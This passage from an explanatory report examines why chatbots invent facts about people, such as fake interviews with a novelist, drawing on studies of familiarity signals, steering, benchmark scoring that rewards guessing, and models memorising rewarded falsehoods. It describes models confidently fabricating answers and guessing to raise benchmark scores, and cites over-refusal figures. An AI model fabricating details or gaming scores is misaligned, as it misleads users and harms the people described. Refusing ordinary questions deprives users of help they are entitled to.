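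In the largest model of each of the four families tested, the measure ranked a real name as more familiar than an invented one between 86 and 93 per cent of the time. It was much less reliable at ranking real names from obscure to famous. In models trained with extra Polish text, familiarity rose with page views, with rank correlations of about 0.28 to 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match. In Google's Gemma-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, which had no such specialization, the correlation never exceeded 0.11. Making Qwen3 bigger hardly helped, while further training on Polish text raised one model's correlation from 0.10 to 0.28. A model may therefore distinguish a real Polish novelist from an invented one and still have little indication of how much it has learned about her.

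Accuracy also rose with fame. Bielik-11B, a Polish model, answered correctly 6 per cent of the time for names in the least-viewed group and 68 per cent for those in the most-viewed. It never declined to answer, and neither did the Qwen3 and PLLuM models Brzezinka also tested, which each gave 1,600 answers, 400 of them about invented names. All three models carried information about how familiar a name was, but it had no visible effect on whether they answered.

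Gemma-4-12B declined in 64 per cent of its answers about real writers but only 3 per cent of those about cities, which looks like a general tendency to decline biographical questions as well as a response to missing knowledge. Despite declining so often, it was mostly right about only 13 of the 149 real names for which it gave answers.

### What steering costs

Brzezinka steered the same model, Gemma-4-12B, and tested it on 42 well-known athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Without steering, it declined to answer 24 per cent of the time for the well-known athletes and 73 per cent for the other two groups combined. When he pushed its internal state towards "familiar", it never declined, and it produced a fluent answer about every obscure or invented athlete. It declined for all 42 well-known athletes when he pushed it far enough towards "unfamiliar".

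Steering can therefore suppress confabulation completely, but at that strength it also suppresses correct answers. Weaker steering might remove many false answers and keep most of the true ones. These results can't show whether it would, because the automatic checks on the steered answers covered blank, repetitive or garbled text but not accuracy. Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals only on questions about unknown names, so their figures don't show how many correct answers the same steering would suppress on other questions. Brzezinka also tested the signal on the same athletes he had used to find it, which may make the effect look stronger than it would on new names.

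Bielik's accuracy figures give a rough idea of the trade-off. If the model declined every question about the least-viewed group, it would withhold about 94 wrong answers for every 6 right ones. Extending the rule to the most-viewed group would withhold 32 wrong answers for every 68 right ones in that group. A sensible cut-off lies between the two and depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer, which is a good deal worse when the answer is an invented interview with a living author.

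A chatbot could also read the familiarity signal without altering it, and decline or run a search when the reading is low. Brzezinka estimated how well this would work by ranking names by familiarity and calculating the error rate at every cut-off. For Bielik the average error rate was 70 per cent, compared with 84 per cent when the model answered everything. That is an improvement, but most answers would still be wrong on this deliberately difficult set of names.

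### Which names models recognize

None of this shows which real people the major chatbots recognize. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, tried to measure that in July 2026 with a score called NameRank. They tested 36 models on 4,685 people, projects, papers and other named things, and the models had to answer using only what they had learned in training. For each name, the researchers gave the model a short description, such as a person's job, employer and field, and told it to reply "unknown" if it didn't recognize the name.

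Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the answers against a reference text. An answer earned a point if it contained at least one specific fact that was true of the right person, that the model could not easily have guessed, and that the description hadn't given away. The score is the share of models that earned the point:

NameRank = (number of models giving such a fact) ÷ 36

A person recognized by nine models scores 0.25. Fictional people and projects scored about 0.02 at most, so lucky guesses rarely counted. Because the score measures only knowledge, a model that invents a whole biography gets zero, the same as one that replies "unknown".

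The study's title comes from its finding that works usually score higher than their creators, as they did in seven of the ten pairs Li and Shi compared. Tianshou, a software library, scored 0.78, while its creator, Jiayi Weng, scored 0.22. Karpathy was an exception, scoring 0.86 to his project nanoGPT's 0.78. All ten pairs involved software projects or AI companies, so the result may not apply to novelists, whose names are on the covers of their books.

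Models were no better at recognizing people when the question also said what each person had made. When Li and Shi added a clause with this information, average recognition changed by −0.01. It had appeared to rise under an earlier scoring rule, but only because the models were repeating the clause.

In an appendix on a smaller set of names, writers scored well, at 0.76 to 0.81 depending on how Li and Shi worded the question, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for computer science professors. But these writers had established reputations, and the scores depend on which model judges the answers. On another sample of answers, GPT-5.1 credited 42 per cent overall, while Gemini credited 57 per cent.

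A model can also score high while knowing little about each writer, because one correct fact is enough. If it can name a novelist's second book, it counts as recognizing her even if it knows nothing about any interview she gave. A model can therefore score 0.8 and still invent a lot about everything else. Most of the 36 models may know many of these writers only slightly, and Ferrando and colleagues left out names of that kind.

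Li and Shi describe a group of "fluent hallucinators" that never replied "unknown" and always produced a confident-looking biography, but they give the per-model figures only in their published data. Across the panel, 84,518 answers other than refusals contained a specific fact that the judge could verify, and 43,831, about a third, did not. That share is high for models explicitly told that they could decline, but it isn't a rate of confabulation, because some of those answers were merely vague.

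Li and Shi disclose that an AI coding agent carried out the experiments and wrote the paper under their direction. They have released the questions, answers and code, and other researchers should use them to check the results.

### Asking the model how much it knows

An author might try asking the chatbot how much it knows about him. Li and Shi tested something similar on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They showed each model thousands of pairs of names, drawn from 400 real and 30 invented ones, and asked which of the two it knew more about. The model could also answer that it knew both equally or recognized neither. The researchers used these choices to rank the names for each model, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results.

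The three rankings were very similar, with correlations of about 0.9. They also correlated with the number of models, out of 36, that recognized each name, at 0.72 to 0.76. But among the names a model knew, its ranking had almost no relation to how well it had scored when asked about them. Li and Shi conclude that the models' reports of what they know reflect general fame.

The last of those correlations is weaker evidence than it looks, because it relies on a single answer per name, whose score depended partly on how detailed the reference text was. The models did better at the simpler task of choosing between two names. When a model had shown that it knew one name but not the other, it chose the known name 63 to 74 per cent of the time and the unknown one 9 to 14 per cent. In 684 pairs of an invented name and a known one, a model chose the invented name only once. A model's report that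 it has never heard of someone therefore seems somewhat informative, but a report that it knows an author well may mean only that the author is well known.

### Obscure people and invented ones

Models seem more likely to decline to answer when a name is entirely made up than when it is real but obscure. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, tested this in a side experiment to their larger study of hallucination in long conversations, using 350 short questions. For each of two subjects, art and research papers, they wrote two sets of 50 questions from the same templates. One set was about real but obscure items, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries or papers with fewer than 50 citations, and the other was about artworks or papers that didn't exist. The remaining 150 questions were about extremely obscure or invented facts in geography, history and science.

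In both art and research, models declined more often on the invented items and had more trouble with the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title leaves no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure real one may leave some. They call this second case a "dangerous middle zone", where the model may guess because a guess has some chance of being right.

A short calculation shows how such a zone could arise:

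P(false answer) = P(model answers) × P(answer is wrong, given that it answers)

Suppose a model answers 15 per cent of questions about invented authors and is always wrong, so that it gives false answers to 15 per cent of the questions. If it answers 60 per cent of questions about slightly known authors and gets 70 per cent of those wrong, the figure is 42 per cent. For famous authors it might answer 98 per cent and get 5 per cent of those wrong, which comes to about 5 per cent. I made up these percentages, but false answers will peak for slightly known authors whenever the share of questions a model answers rises faster than its knowledge. A model that never declines has no such peak, and its false answers become rarer as people become better known, as Bielik's did.

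The NameRank results seem to suggest the opposite. Li and Shi found that models refused many questions about low-scoring groups, and they describe the models as honestly declining on obscure names. But their question told the models to reply "unknown" if they didn't recognize the name, and someone looking for reviews of a book is unlikely to add that instruction. They also found that models decline more often for obscure people than for famous ones, while Fan and colleagues found that models decline less often for obscure real things than for invented ones. Both findings can be true. The 43,831 answers that earned no point show that the instruction didn't stop models from answering when they lacked a usable fact.

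Brzezinka's results for athletes challenge the middle zone more directly. Before any steering, Gemma-4-12B declined for 81 per cent of the obscure real athletes and 64 per cent of the invented ones, the reverse of what Fan and colleagues found. With 42 names in each group, the gap could be due to chance. The pattern may also vary between models, as the effect of extra reasoning did in Fan and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-5.2 declined more often with reasoning switched on and DeepSeek's models tended to decline less often.

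### An author with a new book

None of these studies examined Gemini's internal signals while it answered Charley, so applying their findings to his case is inference. His name and even his book's title had probably appeared in Gemini's training data, but any interviews about the book would have been too recent to be included. If Gemini works like Claude 3.5 Haiku, the familiar name and title could have suppressed its default refusal even though Gemini had no interviews to recall.

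On this account, a first-time novelist with an unusual name should be safer from invented interviews than an author who has published a few books, at least with a model that sometimes declines to answer. A first-time novelist who shares a name with a footballer would lose that protection, because the footballer would make the name familiar to the model. An author from a small country might also be worse off if, as in Brzezinka's Polish tests, the model can detect that she is real but not how little information it has about her.

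Someone could test this fairly simply by asking the same model for early reviews of forthcoming books by 50 fictitious authors, 50 slightly known ones and 50 famous ones, repeating each request several times with web search turned off, and counting the interviews and reviews it invents. If the model invented as many for the fictitious authors as for the slightly known ones, familiarity would be the wrong explanation for what happened to Charley.

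Being published before a model's training cut-off may not help an author much. Li and Shi looked at engineers whose names appeared in the author lists of two major AI reports. Models trained after a report's publication showed little or no gain in recognizing its authors, and less than they showed for established researchers over the same period. A single mention in a long list is an extreme case, and a book with reviews and interviews should give a model more to learn from. Still, an author shouldn't assume that next year's model will have learned his real interviews just because they are online by then.

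Familiarity also can't explain every case in the previous section. Westmore's question about Havening contained no name for the model to recognize.

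## Why the model fills the gap with a guess

A familiar name can stop a model from declining to answer, but that doesn't explain why the model then produces a specific falsehood, or why developers haven't trained the problem away. Three OpenAI researchers and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech offer one influential explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). They argue that the first stage of training leads to plausible falsehoods even when every training text is true, and that the tests developers rely on afterwards reward guessing. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which added an experiment on four commercial models.

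### A birthday and a dissertation

In May 2025 the team asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the lead author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn.

They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" (Carnegie Mellon University, 2001). ChatGPT named the right university but gave the year as 2002 and the title as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek gave a 2005 Harvard thesis on algebraic methods, and Meta's Llama gave a 2007 MIT thesis on learning and playing games. None of the three searched the web. All three invented titles are plausible for someone in his field.

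The theory starts from a difference between patterns and arbitrary facts. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur in millions of documents. But Kalai's birthday is arbitrary, so a model can't infer it from his name, job or publications if the date wasn't in its training data.

To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with sorting them. Imagine a pile of plausible statements, half of them true and half false, and a program that must label each one. Any language model can do this job if we label a statement "true" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. The team proves that

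share of false statements written ≥ 2 × share of statements mislabelled − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of false ones. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and how often things occur in its training text. Both corrections are usually small. With birthdays, for example, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The first stage of training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling them. If the sorting program can do no better than chance, it mislabels half the statements, and the minimum share of falsehoods approaches 100 per cent.

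A second theorem gives a number that someone could, in principle, count in the training data. Let s be the share of N training examples that concern a fact seen exactly once. Then, with at least 99 per cent probability,

share of false answers ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers available for each question. Suppose 20 per cent of a billion examples are birthdays that appear only once. The two middle terms each subtract about half a percentage point, so a model with δ near zero will get at least 19 per cent of such questions wrong. With only a million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8 per cent.

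Facts that appear only once in the training data matter because they help estimate how much is missing from it. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the sightings in a naturalist's notebook are of species recorded only once, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that the next bird will be a species not in the notebook. Similarly, a training set in which many people's birthdays appear only once implies that many other people's birthdays are missing, and the model has to guess those.

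A model could avoid all these errors by writing "I don't know" every time. The first stage of training doesn't produce such a model, because it rewards resemblance to real text, and obituary writers seldom write that they don't know when the person was born. The theorem's minimum still applies when the training data includes some expressions of ignorance.

The minimum applies only to models whose probabilities match their training text, and post-training can break that match. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the work, therefore says that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can decline to answer. The proof also assumes that the training text contains no errors, though the team expects the errors in real text to make the problem worse.

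The definition of a fact has also caused problems. Kalai and Vempala published an earlier version of the framework in 2024, and *Innovation* (2026), a theory paper, points out that this version counts anything the source of the training text would contain as a fact. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore be "hallucinating" if it mentioned a real radio interview that Wikipedia had left out. The 2025 paper drops this definition and divides plausible statements into valid ones and errors.

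Invented books are harder to explain with this theory. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues observe that people tend to mention a publication many times, on the writer's website, in a CV and in other people's references. Few publications should therefore be mentioned only once, yet invented references are among the best-known confabulations. The team suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If so, the dissertation example illustrates a different weakness from the birthday example.

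The formula fits Charley's interviews even less well. Kalai has a birthday, whether or not it appeared in the training data, but Charley had given no such interviews. The only correct replies were "There were none" or "I don't know of any." The theory counts an invented interview as an error, but we can't predict how often such errors will happen from the number of facts that appear only once in the training data.

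### Why an interview

The distinction between patterns and arbitrary facts helps explain the form of Charley's inventions, although neither version of the paper discusses interviews. Author interviews follow a pattern that appears very often in training text. A journalist challenges the author on the book's argument, the author answers with a vivid phrase, and the article names the programme or newspaper. Who appeared on which programme in which week is an arbitrary fact, usually recorded in few places. A model can learn the pattern thoroughly while learning hardly any of these facts, and it will then write a convincing interview that never took place.

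The same reasoning may explain why Charley's request for reviews produced conversations. Articles and publishers' pages about a new book often mix reviews with interviews, broadcasts and launch events, so a request for early reviews of a named book makes all of these more probable in the answer. Once the answer contains a journalist's question, a quotable reply is likely to come next, and the most likely venue is a well-known outlet that covers the book's subject.

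Lin's Senate testimony and Buhlert's podcast roles look similar, as if the model had filled in a typical career for someone in each field.

All of this is inference from how the models work. It also deserves suspicion, because one can make up a similar explanation for almost any plausible falsehood after reading it. Researchers could test it with Olmo, a family of models whose developers publish the training text. They could count how often pages about new books, albums and research papers in that text contain interviews, then ask the model for early reactions to forthcoming examples of each. If it invented as many radio interviews for chemists as for authors, that would be strong evidence against the explanation.

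### What a test pays for a guess

Post-training could teach a model to say that it knows of no reviews. Kalai and colleagues think that developers have been slow to achieve this because of how they measure progress. Developers compare models on benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, and most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know."

Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of guessing an answer correctly. Its expected score is

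0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05

Declining earns 0, so the guess is worth making. It would be worth making at one chance in a million. If the test deducts 3 points for each wrong answer, the same guess has an expected score of

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (−3) = −2.80

and declining is much better. For any penalty L and chance p of being right, a guess pays only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 sets the bar at 50 per cent, a penalty of 3 at 75 per cent and a penalty of 9 at 90 per cent. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for 75 per cent as 2. Its own formula gives 3, the figure in *Nature*.)

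The way a test scores wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models can correctly answer the same 600 questions out of 1,000. The first declines to answer the other 400. The second guesses at them and gets 20 right and 380 wrong. With one point for each right answer and no penalty for wrong ones, the second model leads by 620 to 600. If each wrong answer loses three points, the first model still scores 600 and the second drops to −520.

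The team checked ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine score answers as simply right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, has another program grade answers on a scale of 1 to 10, but admitting ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini gets slightly more right answers than its GPT-5-mini, so a leaderboard that shows only accuracy ranks o4-mini higher. But o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini declines far more often and makes many fewer errors.

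Vempala described the original work as "entirely theoretical" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI. Kalai and colleagues partly addressed this in the later experiment, which gave the SimpleQA questions to four models, first normally and then with a safeguard. Under the safeguard, the model answered each question twice, separately, and declined to answer if it judged that its two answers disagreed.

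The share of all questions that a model got wrong equals its plain accuracy minus its score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, and both figures are published.

| Model | Right, normally | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, normally | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

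The safeguard cut GPT-5's errors by more than two-thirds but also lowered its accuracy by 7 points. Most people looking up facts about a living person would accept that trade, but a developer who wanted the top place on an accuracy leaderboard would reject it.

The experiment tests what a scoring rule would favour, but not whether scoring rules made these models guess. To test that, someone would have to post-train two copies of one model, rewarding the first for accuracy alone and penalizing the second for errors, then compare how often each invents things for ordinary users. Leaderboards plausibly shape the finished chatbots, since companies advertise their benchmark results, but this is still an inference from how the industry behaves.

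### The proposed remedy and its critics

Kalai and colleagues want the scoring rule written into each benchmark question, which they call an open rubric. For example, if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the model should decline unless it is more than 50 per cent sure. Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and several national exams have done it. The new parts of the proposal are announcing the penalty and building it into the benchmarks people already follow, because a few specialist tests for confabulation can't outweigh dozens of famous ones that reward guessing.

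In their experiment, open rubrics removed the conflict between honesty and rank. The safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty they tried, including zero. (With no penalty, declining makes no sense, so the model used its two attempts to choose the better answer.)

The results were less encouraging when the researchers raised the penalty, in effect telling the models that a mistake would lose them 3 or 9 points. Without the safeguard, all four still guessed so often that they scored below zero, worse than a program that always printed "I don't know". Stating the penalty isn't enough by itself. Today's models would also have to get better at judging how likely they are to be right, and a user shouldn't expect too much from adding "only answer if you're sure" to a question.

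A model that avoids guessing may decline too many questions. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark about named people and things, found that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of its questions, and that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B declined 56 per cent. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model which declines should also tell users where they might find the answer. In Charley's case, a pointer to the programmes' episode lists would have been more useful than a bare refusal or an invented broadcast.

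Kalai and colleagues also concede that hardly anyone types a confidence threshold into a chatbot. Charley asked for reviews and didn't say how much a mistake would matter to him. A model might learn to be careful when a question includes a penalty and go on guessing when it doesn't. The researchers reply that an unstated penalty is worse for testing, because each developer could reasonably assume a different one and no single model would then be best. This is a good reason to prefer open rubrics in exams, but a weaker reason to expect that the caution will carry over to ordinary conversation.

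The marking scheme is also crude. It has only three categories, right, wrong and declined, so it has none for a reply that gives a probable answer and says that it is uncertain. It treats a wrong publication year and an invented accusation as equal. Longer answers are even harder to mark. The team suggests counting a biography as an error if it contains any falsehood, but under that rule Gemini's first answer to Charley, which summarized the book decently, scores the same as complete nonsense. An answer with ten independent details, each 90 per cent likely to be right, would fail about two times in three.

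Developers also don't have to wait for leaderboards to change. OpenAI, which employs most of the paper's authors, could penalize errors in its own training whatever other people's benchmarks reward. According to the paper, the obstacle is commercial, because reducing confabulation often lowers headline accuracy, which discourages adoption. This is probably true, and if so, companies are choosing to accept more confabulation in order to encourage adoption.

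Better models and web search won't remove the incentive to guess, the authors argue, because some questions have no available answer. If a model scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including admitting it doesn't know, it should still guess when its search finds nothing. Questions about interviews promoting a book that hasn't come out yet are a clear example.

### What post-training can add

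Gaps in the training text lead a model to guess, but post-training can also teach it new falsehoods. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers commonly train these models by checking only the final answer. If it is right, the training reinforces the whole attempt, including any false statements in the reasoning.

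In their example, a model is asked a question whose answer is Mount Everest. While reasoning, it writes that Everest is in Arizona, then corrects itself. Because the final answer is right, the sentence about Arizona is rewarded along with the rest. They found that between about 27 and 55 per cent of the reasoning sentences contained a false statement, depending on the model and the questions.

Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models on two sets of questions, one about articles and short books and the other about general knowledge. They collected false statements from rewarded attempts, turned each into a multiple-choice question with the falsehood as an option, and tested the model at intervals during training. Their score was the average rate at which the model chose the falsehood after the reward, minus the rate just before it. For comparison, they did the same with false statements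 about questions the models never trained on.

The models became 4.83 percentage points more likely to choose the rewarded falsehoods, but only 0.17 points more likely to choose the others. They absorbed the falsehoods they had corrected about as strongly as those they had left uncorrected. The effect was strongest on the hardest questions and lasted through a second round of training.

The researchers then replaced one option with "None of the above", which was the correct choice. Models picked this option 7.23 points less often on average after a falsehood had earned a reward. The drop ranged from about 4 points to nearly 18.

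These are changes of a few points in a multiple-choice test, and the authors warn against reading them as rates of confabulation in ordinary answers. They checked that the falsehoods also became more probable as free text. Another AI model, GPT-4.1-mini, labelled which statements were false, so some labels will be wrong.

For questions outside the training set, the study found no consistent change in how often models chose "None of the above", so it doesn't show that this kind of training makes models less willing to admit ignorance in general. The damage was limited to particular falsehoods, and it is very unlikely that Gemini's training had rewarded one about Charley's appearance on *Rear Vision*. The study is better evidence that a chatbot can repeat the same false claim about an author to many users because it happened to make that claim during training and was rewarded for it.

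Models may also have a more general tendency to invent. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Anthropic researchers looked for directions in a model's internal state that correspond to traits such as malice, flattery and what they called hallucination. The hallucination direction concerns a general way of answering, unlike the familiarity signals in the previous section, which concern particular names.

To find one, researchers write pairs of opposing instructions, have the model answer the same questions under both, and subtract the average internal states:

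direction = average state when showing the trait − average state when showing its opposite

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adapted the method to models without post-training and studied other traits. For each trait, it used five pairs of instructions and 20 questions to find the direction, then 20 new questions to test it. Steering the model along this direction should bring out the trait, and the Anthropic team reported that this worked for hallucination. The team also found that when further training made a model more prone to a trait, intentionally or not, the model's internal state had usually shifted along the matching direction.

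Developers might therefore be able to use the direction to check whether new training data is making a model more inclined to invent. *Steering at the Source* (2026), a later study that extracts the same trait, defines it as trying to fabricate details to seem more knowledgeable or authoritative. That definition describes a motive, but the method measures a difference between two sets of answers, one of which the researchers obtained by asking for fabrication. This does not show whether the same direction is active when a model invents an interview without being asked to. Researchers could check by recording an open model's internal state when it does so.

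### How often models guess

Published rates of confabulation are easy to misread because they are calculated in two different ways. Some give the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. Others count only the questions it couldn't answer correctly, and give the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. A model that knows a great deal can have a low rate on the first measure and a very high rate on the second.

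PersonQA, OpenAI's test of questions about people, is the closest to this report's subject. OpenAI published results for three models in the April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini (the document of test results that accompanies a release). The older o1 answered 47 per cent of the questions correctly and hallucinated on 16 per cent. The newer o3 answered 59 per cent correctly and hallucinated on 33 per cent. The smaller o4-mini answered 36 per cent correctly and hallucinated on 48 per cent.

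Many people took this to mean that newer models had become less truthful, though o3 was also right more often. The change looks worse when we count only the questions each model failed to answer correctly. If both figures are shares of all questions, as they appear to be, o1 gave a false answer to about 30 per cent of those it failed, o3 to 80 per cent and o4-mini to 75 per cent. These models have since been replaced, but the pattern has come back.

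*KGHaluBench* includes two models with equal knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described the person or thing in question acceptably 38.8 per cent of the time. But Gemma hardly ever declined to answer, so its answers were false on 58.67 per cent of all questions, compared with 30 per cent for Llama. As a share of the questions each model failed to answer properly, that is about 96 per cent for Gemma and 49 per cent for Llama.

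AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. Its questions aren't specifically about people, and the models answer without searching. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, sort the answers into correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a), and calculate three figures:

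accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate uses the second denominator, which excludes questions the model answered correctly. Multiplying the rate by the share of questions the model did not answer correctly gives its errors as a share of all questions. The table's figures for Claude 4.1 Opus are derived from its accuracy and index.

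| Model (November 2025) | Right, all questions | Wrong, all questions | Wrong, among those not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku knew the least of these four and guessed the least. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index of the 36 models, at 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have come fourth, a weakness in the index that critics of Kalai's proposal would expect.

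Later results suggest that models still guess even though they know more. The website Live in the Future lists AA-Omniscience hallucination rates of 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. This secondhand source warrants some caution, especially because it divides GPT-5.5's hallucination rate by its accuracy of 57 per cent to get 1.51 confident wrong answers for every right one. The two percentages have different denominators. The 86 per cent applies only to the 43 per cent of questions that GPT-5.5 didn't get right, so the model answered about 37 per cent of all questions wrongly, or about 0.65 wrong answers for every right one.

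If those figures are accurate, GPT-5.5 made fewer errors overall than GPT-5, 37 per cent compared with 49, but guessed slightly more often when it didn't know the answer. Someone asking about well-documented subjects would notice an improvement, but someone asking about last week's interviews with a moderately well-known author would not, because the model can answer almost none of these questions without a search.

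Artificial Analysis, like Li and Shi, encourages models to decline when they are unsure. Ordinary users rarely do this, so they might get worse results than the benchmark suggests.

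## Why asking for more detail brings more invention

Most of the tests described so far involved one question and one scored answer, but people using a chatbot usually ask another question. When Charley asked follow-up questions about when his supposed interviews took place and with whom, the chatbot named three programmes and a webinar.

A question such as "When was the interview?" could lead a chatbot to invent more for four reasons. It asks for a detail, which may be wrong even if everything before it was right. It assumes that an interview took place. It comes after the chatbot's earlier answers, which are now part of the prompt. It is also a request, and developers train models to fulfil requests. All four applied to Charley's questions, so we can't tell from his exchange which mattered most. Researchers have studied them largely separately, though mostly with questions about other subjects.

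### Every detail is a chance to be wrong

Suppose a novelist did a little publicity last year and a model learned something about it in training. The model answers that she gave an interview to a certain broadcaster, on a certain programme, on a certain date. Say there is a 0.8 chance that an interview took place. If it did, there is a 0.2 chance that the model has named the right outlet. If the outlet is right, the programme has a 0.3 chance of being right, and if the programme is right too, the date has a 0.1 chance. The chance that the whole statement is true is

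0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0048

or about one in 200. These probabilities are made up, but with any others the full statement still can't be more likely than its first part. If the answer had stopped at "she gave an interview", it would have been right four times in five. Readers can easily get this backwards, because a programme and a date make an answer sound better informed. In Charley's case the first number was zero, so no date could have been right.

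Biographies are convenient for measuring the effect because they contain many small, checkable facts. *FActScore* (2023), an early study of accuracy in long answers, used the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name. Human annotators split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and others checked these against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 42.5, 58.3 and 71.5 per cent of the facts from the three systems tested. All three systems are long out of date, and the scores may be slightly too low, because a true fact missing from Wikipedia counts as a failure.

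Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, used a similar method to test how asking for a longer answer affects its accuracy. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people, varying only the requested length. A program checked each claim against a Wikipedia page and, if that failed, against Google's search results. Its verdicts matched those of the majority of three human checkers on 89 per cent of a sample of 786 claims.

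In 100-word biographies, 94.5 per cent of the facts were correct. The figure was 92.2 per cent at 200 words and 90.5 per cent at about 500 words. Accuracy declines only mildly, but the number of errors grows much more because longer biographies also contain more facts. If a 500-word biography contains five times as many facts as a 100-word one, it contains almost nine times as many false ones.

One of the 183 was Nisar Ahmad Kakru, an Indian judge. In its 100-word biography, GPT-4o wrote that he served as chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court from February 2010. In the 200-word version, it wrongly wrote that he rose to the post in 2009.

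To look for the cause, Zhao and colleagues then asked GPT-4o for 400 words on a person's early life and, separately, 400 words on the same person's career. They compared these with single answers that gave 200 words to each subject. Accuracy was 86.0 per cent when an answer covered one subject and 88.3 per cent when it covered both. Repeating the test with early life and personal life gave 82.5 and 85.4 per cent. The team concludes that the model uses up its more reliable facts and then adds less certain ones. They inferred this from the answers, because OpenAI doesn't let outsiders examine GPT-4o's internal state.

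If they are right, repeated questions about one radio interview are close to the worst case, because the subject is very narrow and a model may have had no reliable facts about it to begin with.

A literature instructor describes something similar in *The Savage Detectives VI*, a blog post about asking ChatGPT to discuss Roberto Bolaño's novel. ChatGPT summarized the plot and themes well. When he asked what became of a character called Belano, it said that he goes to Africa and is "possibly present during a conflict", which is vague but not far wrong. When he pressed for more, it said that readers often take the place to be Liberia or Angola, "though the novel is oblique". According to the instructor, the novel clearly puts Belano in both countries. He noticed more mistakes as he asked for more detail. He suspects that ChatGPT was drawing on critics' interpretations, which would cover the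 novel's themes much more than its characters' whereabouts. This is one transcript about a book, so it is only an illustration.

### Questions that assume the event happened

Someone who asks "When was the interview?" presupposes, or takes for granted, that there was one. If there wasn't, any date is wrong, and the only good reply is to correct that presupposition. But people mostly ask this about interviews that took place, so in the text a model learns from, the question is likely to be followed by a date. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) gives a similar account, in which a false premise in the prompt strengthens a learned association with a false answer.

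In *DecoPrompt*, Xu and Ma (2024) tested this with real people and books. They used only questions that the model could answer correctly when asked directly, so that ignorance couldn't explain the errors. Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 correctly named Jack Finney as the author of the time-travel novel *Time and Again*. The researchers then told it that the actress Monica Barbaro had written the book and asked for more information. The model called her "an American author and actress" and described a plot about a young woman named Emily. It had also correctly attributed *Them: Adventures with Extremists* to Jon Ronson, but when told that the Iranian actress Golshifteh Farahani had written it, the model accepted this and described the book as her memoir.

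Like the inventions in Charley's exchange, these connect a real person to a real title or venue through something that never happened. But Xu and Ma stated the falsehood outright in their prompts, while Charley's questions assumed something Gemini had already said.

Small changes of wording could change the result. When the researchers introduced Barbaro by one of her television roles instead of her date and place of birth, the same model replied that it couldn't find any information about her writing the book. Across 1,000 prompts of this kind, the models tested invented more when the prompt was harder for them to predict. Xu and Ma measured this as the average surprise per fragment of the prompt:

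surprise = −(1/m) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₘ | x₁ … xₘ₋₁)]

Here m is the number of fragments and each p is the probability the model gives a fragment based on the ones before it. Their remedy is to paraphrase a question several times and submit the most predictable version, which reduced invention on both their sets of questions. Ordinary users don't see these probabilities, but they can learn from the Barbaro example that an answer may depend on wording that has nothing to do with the facts.

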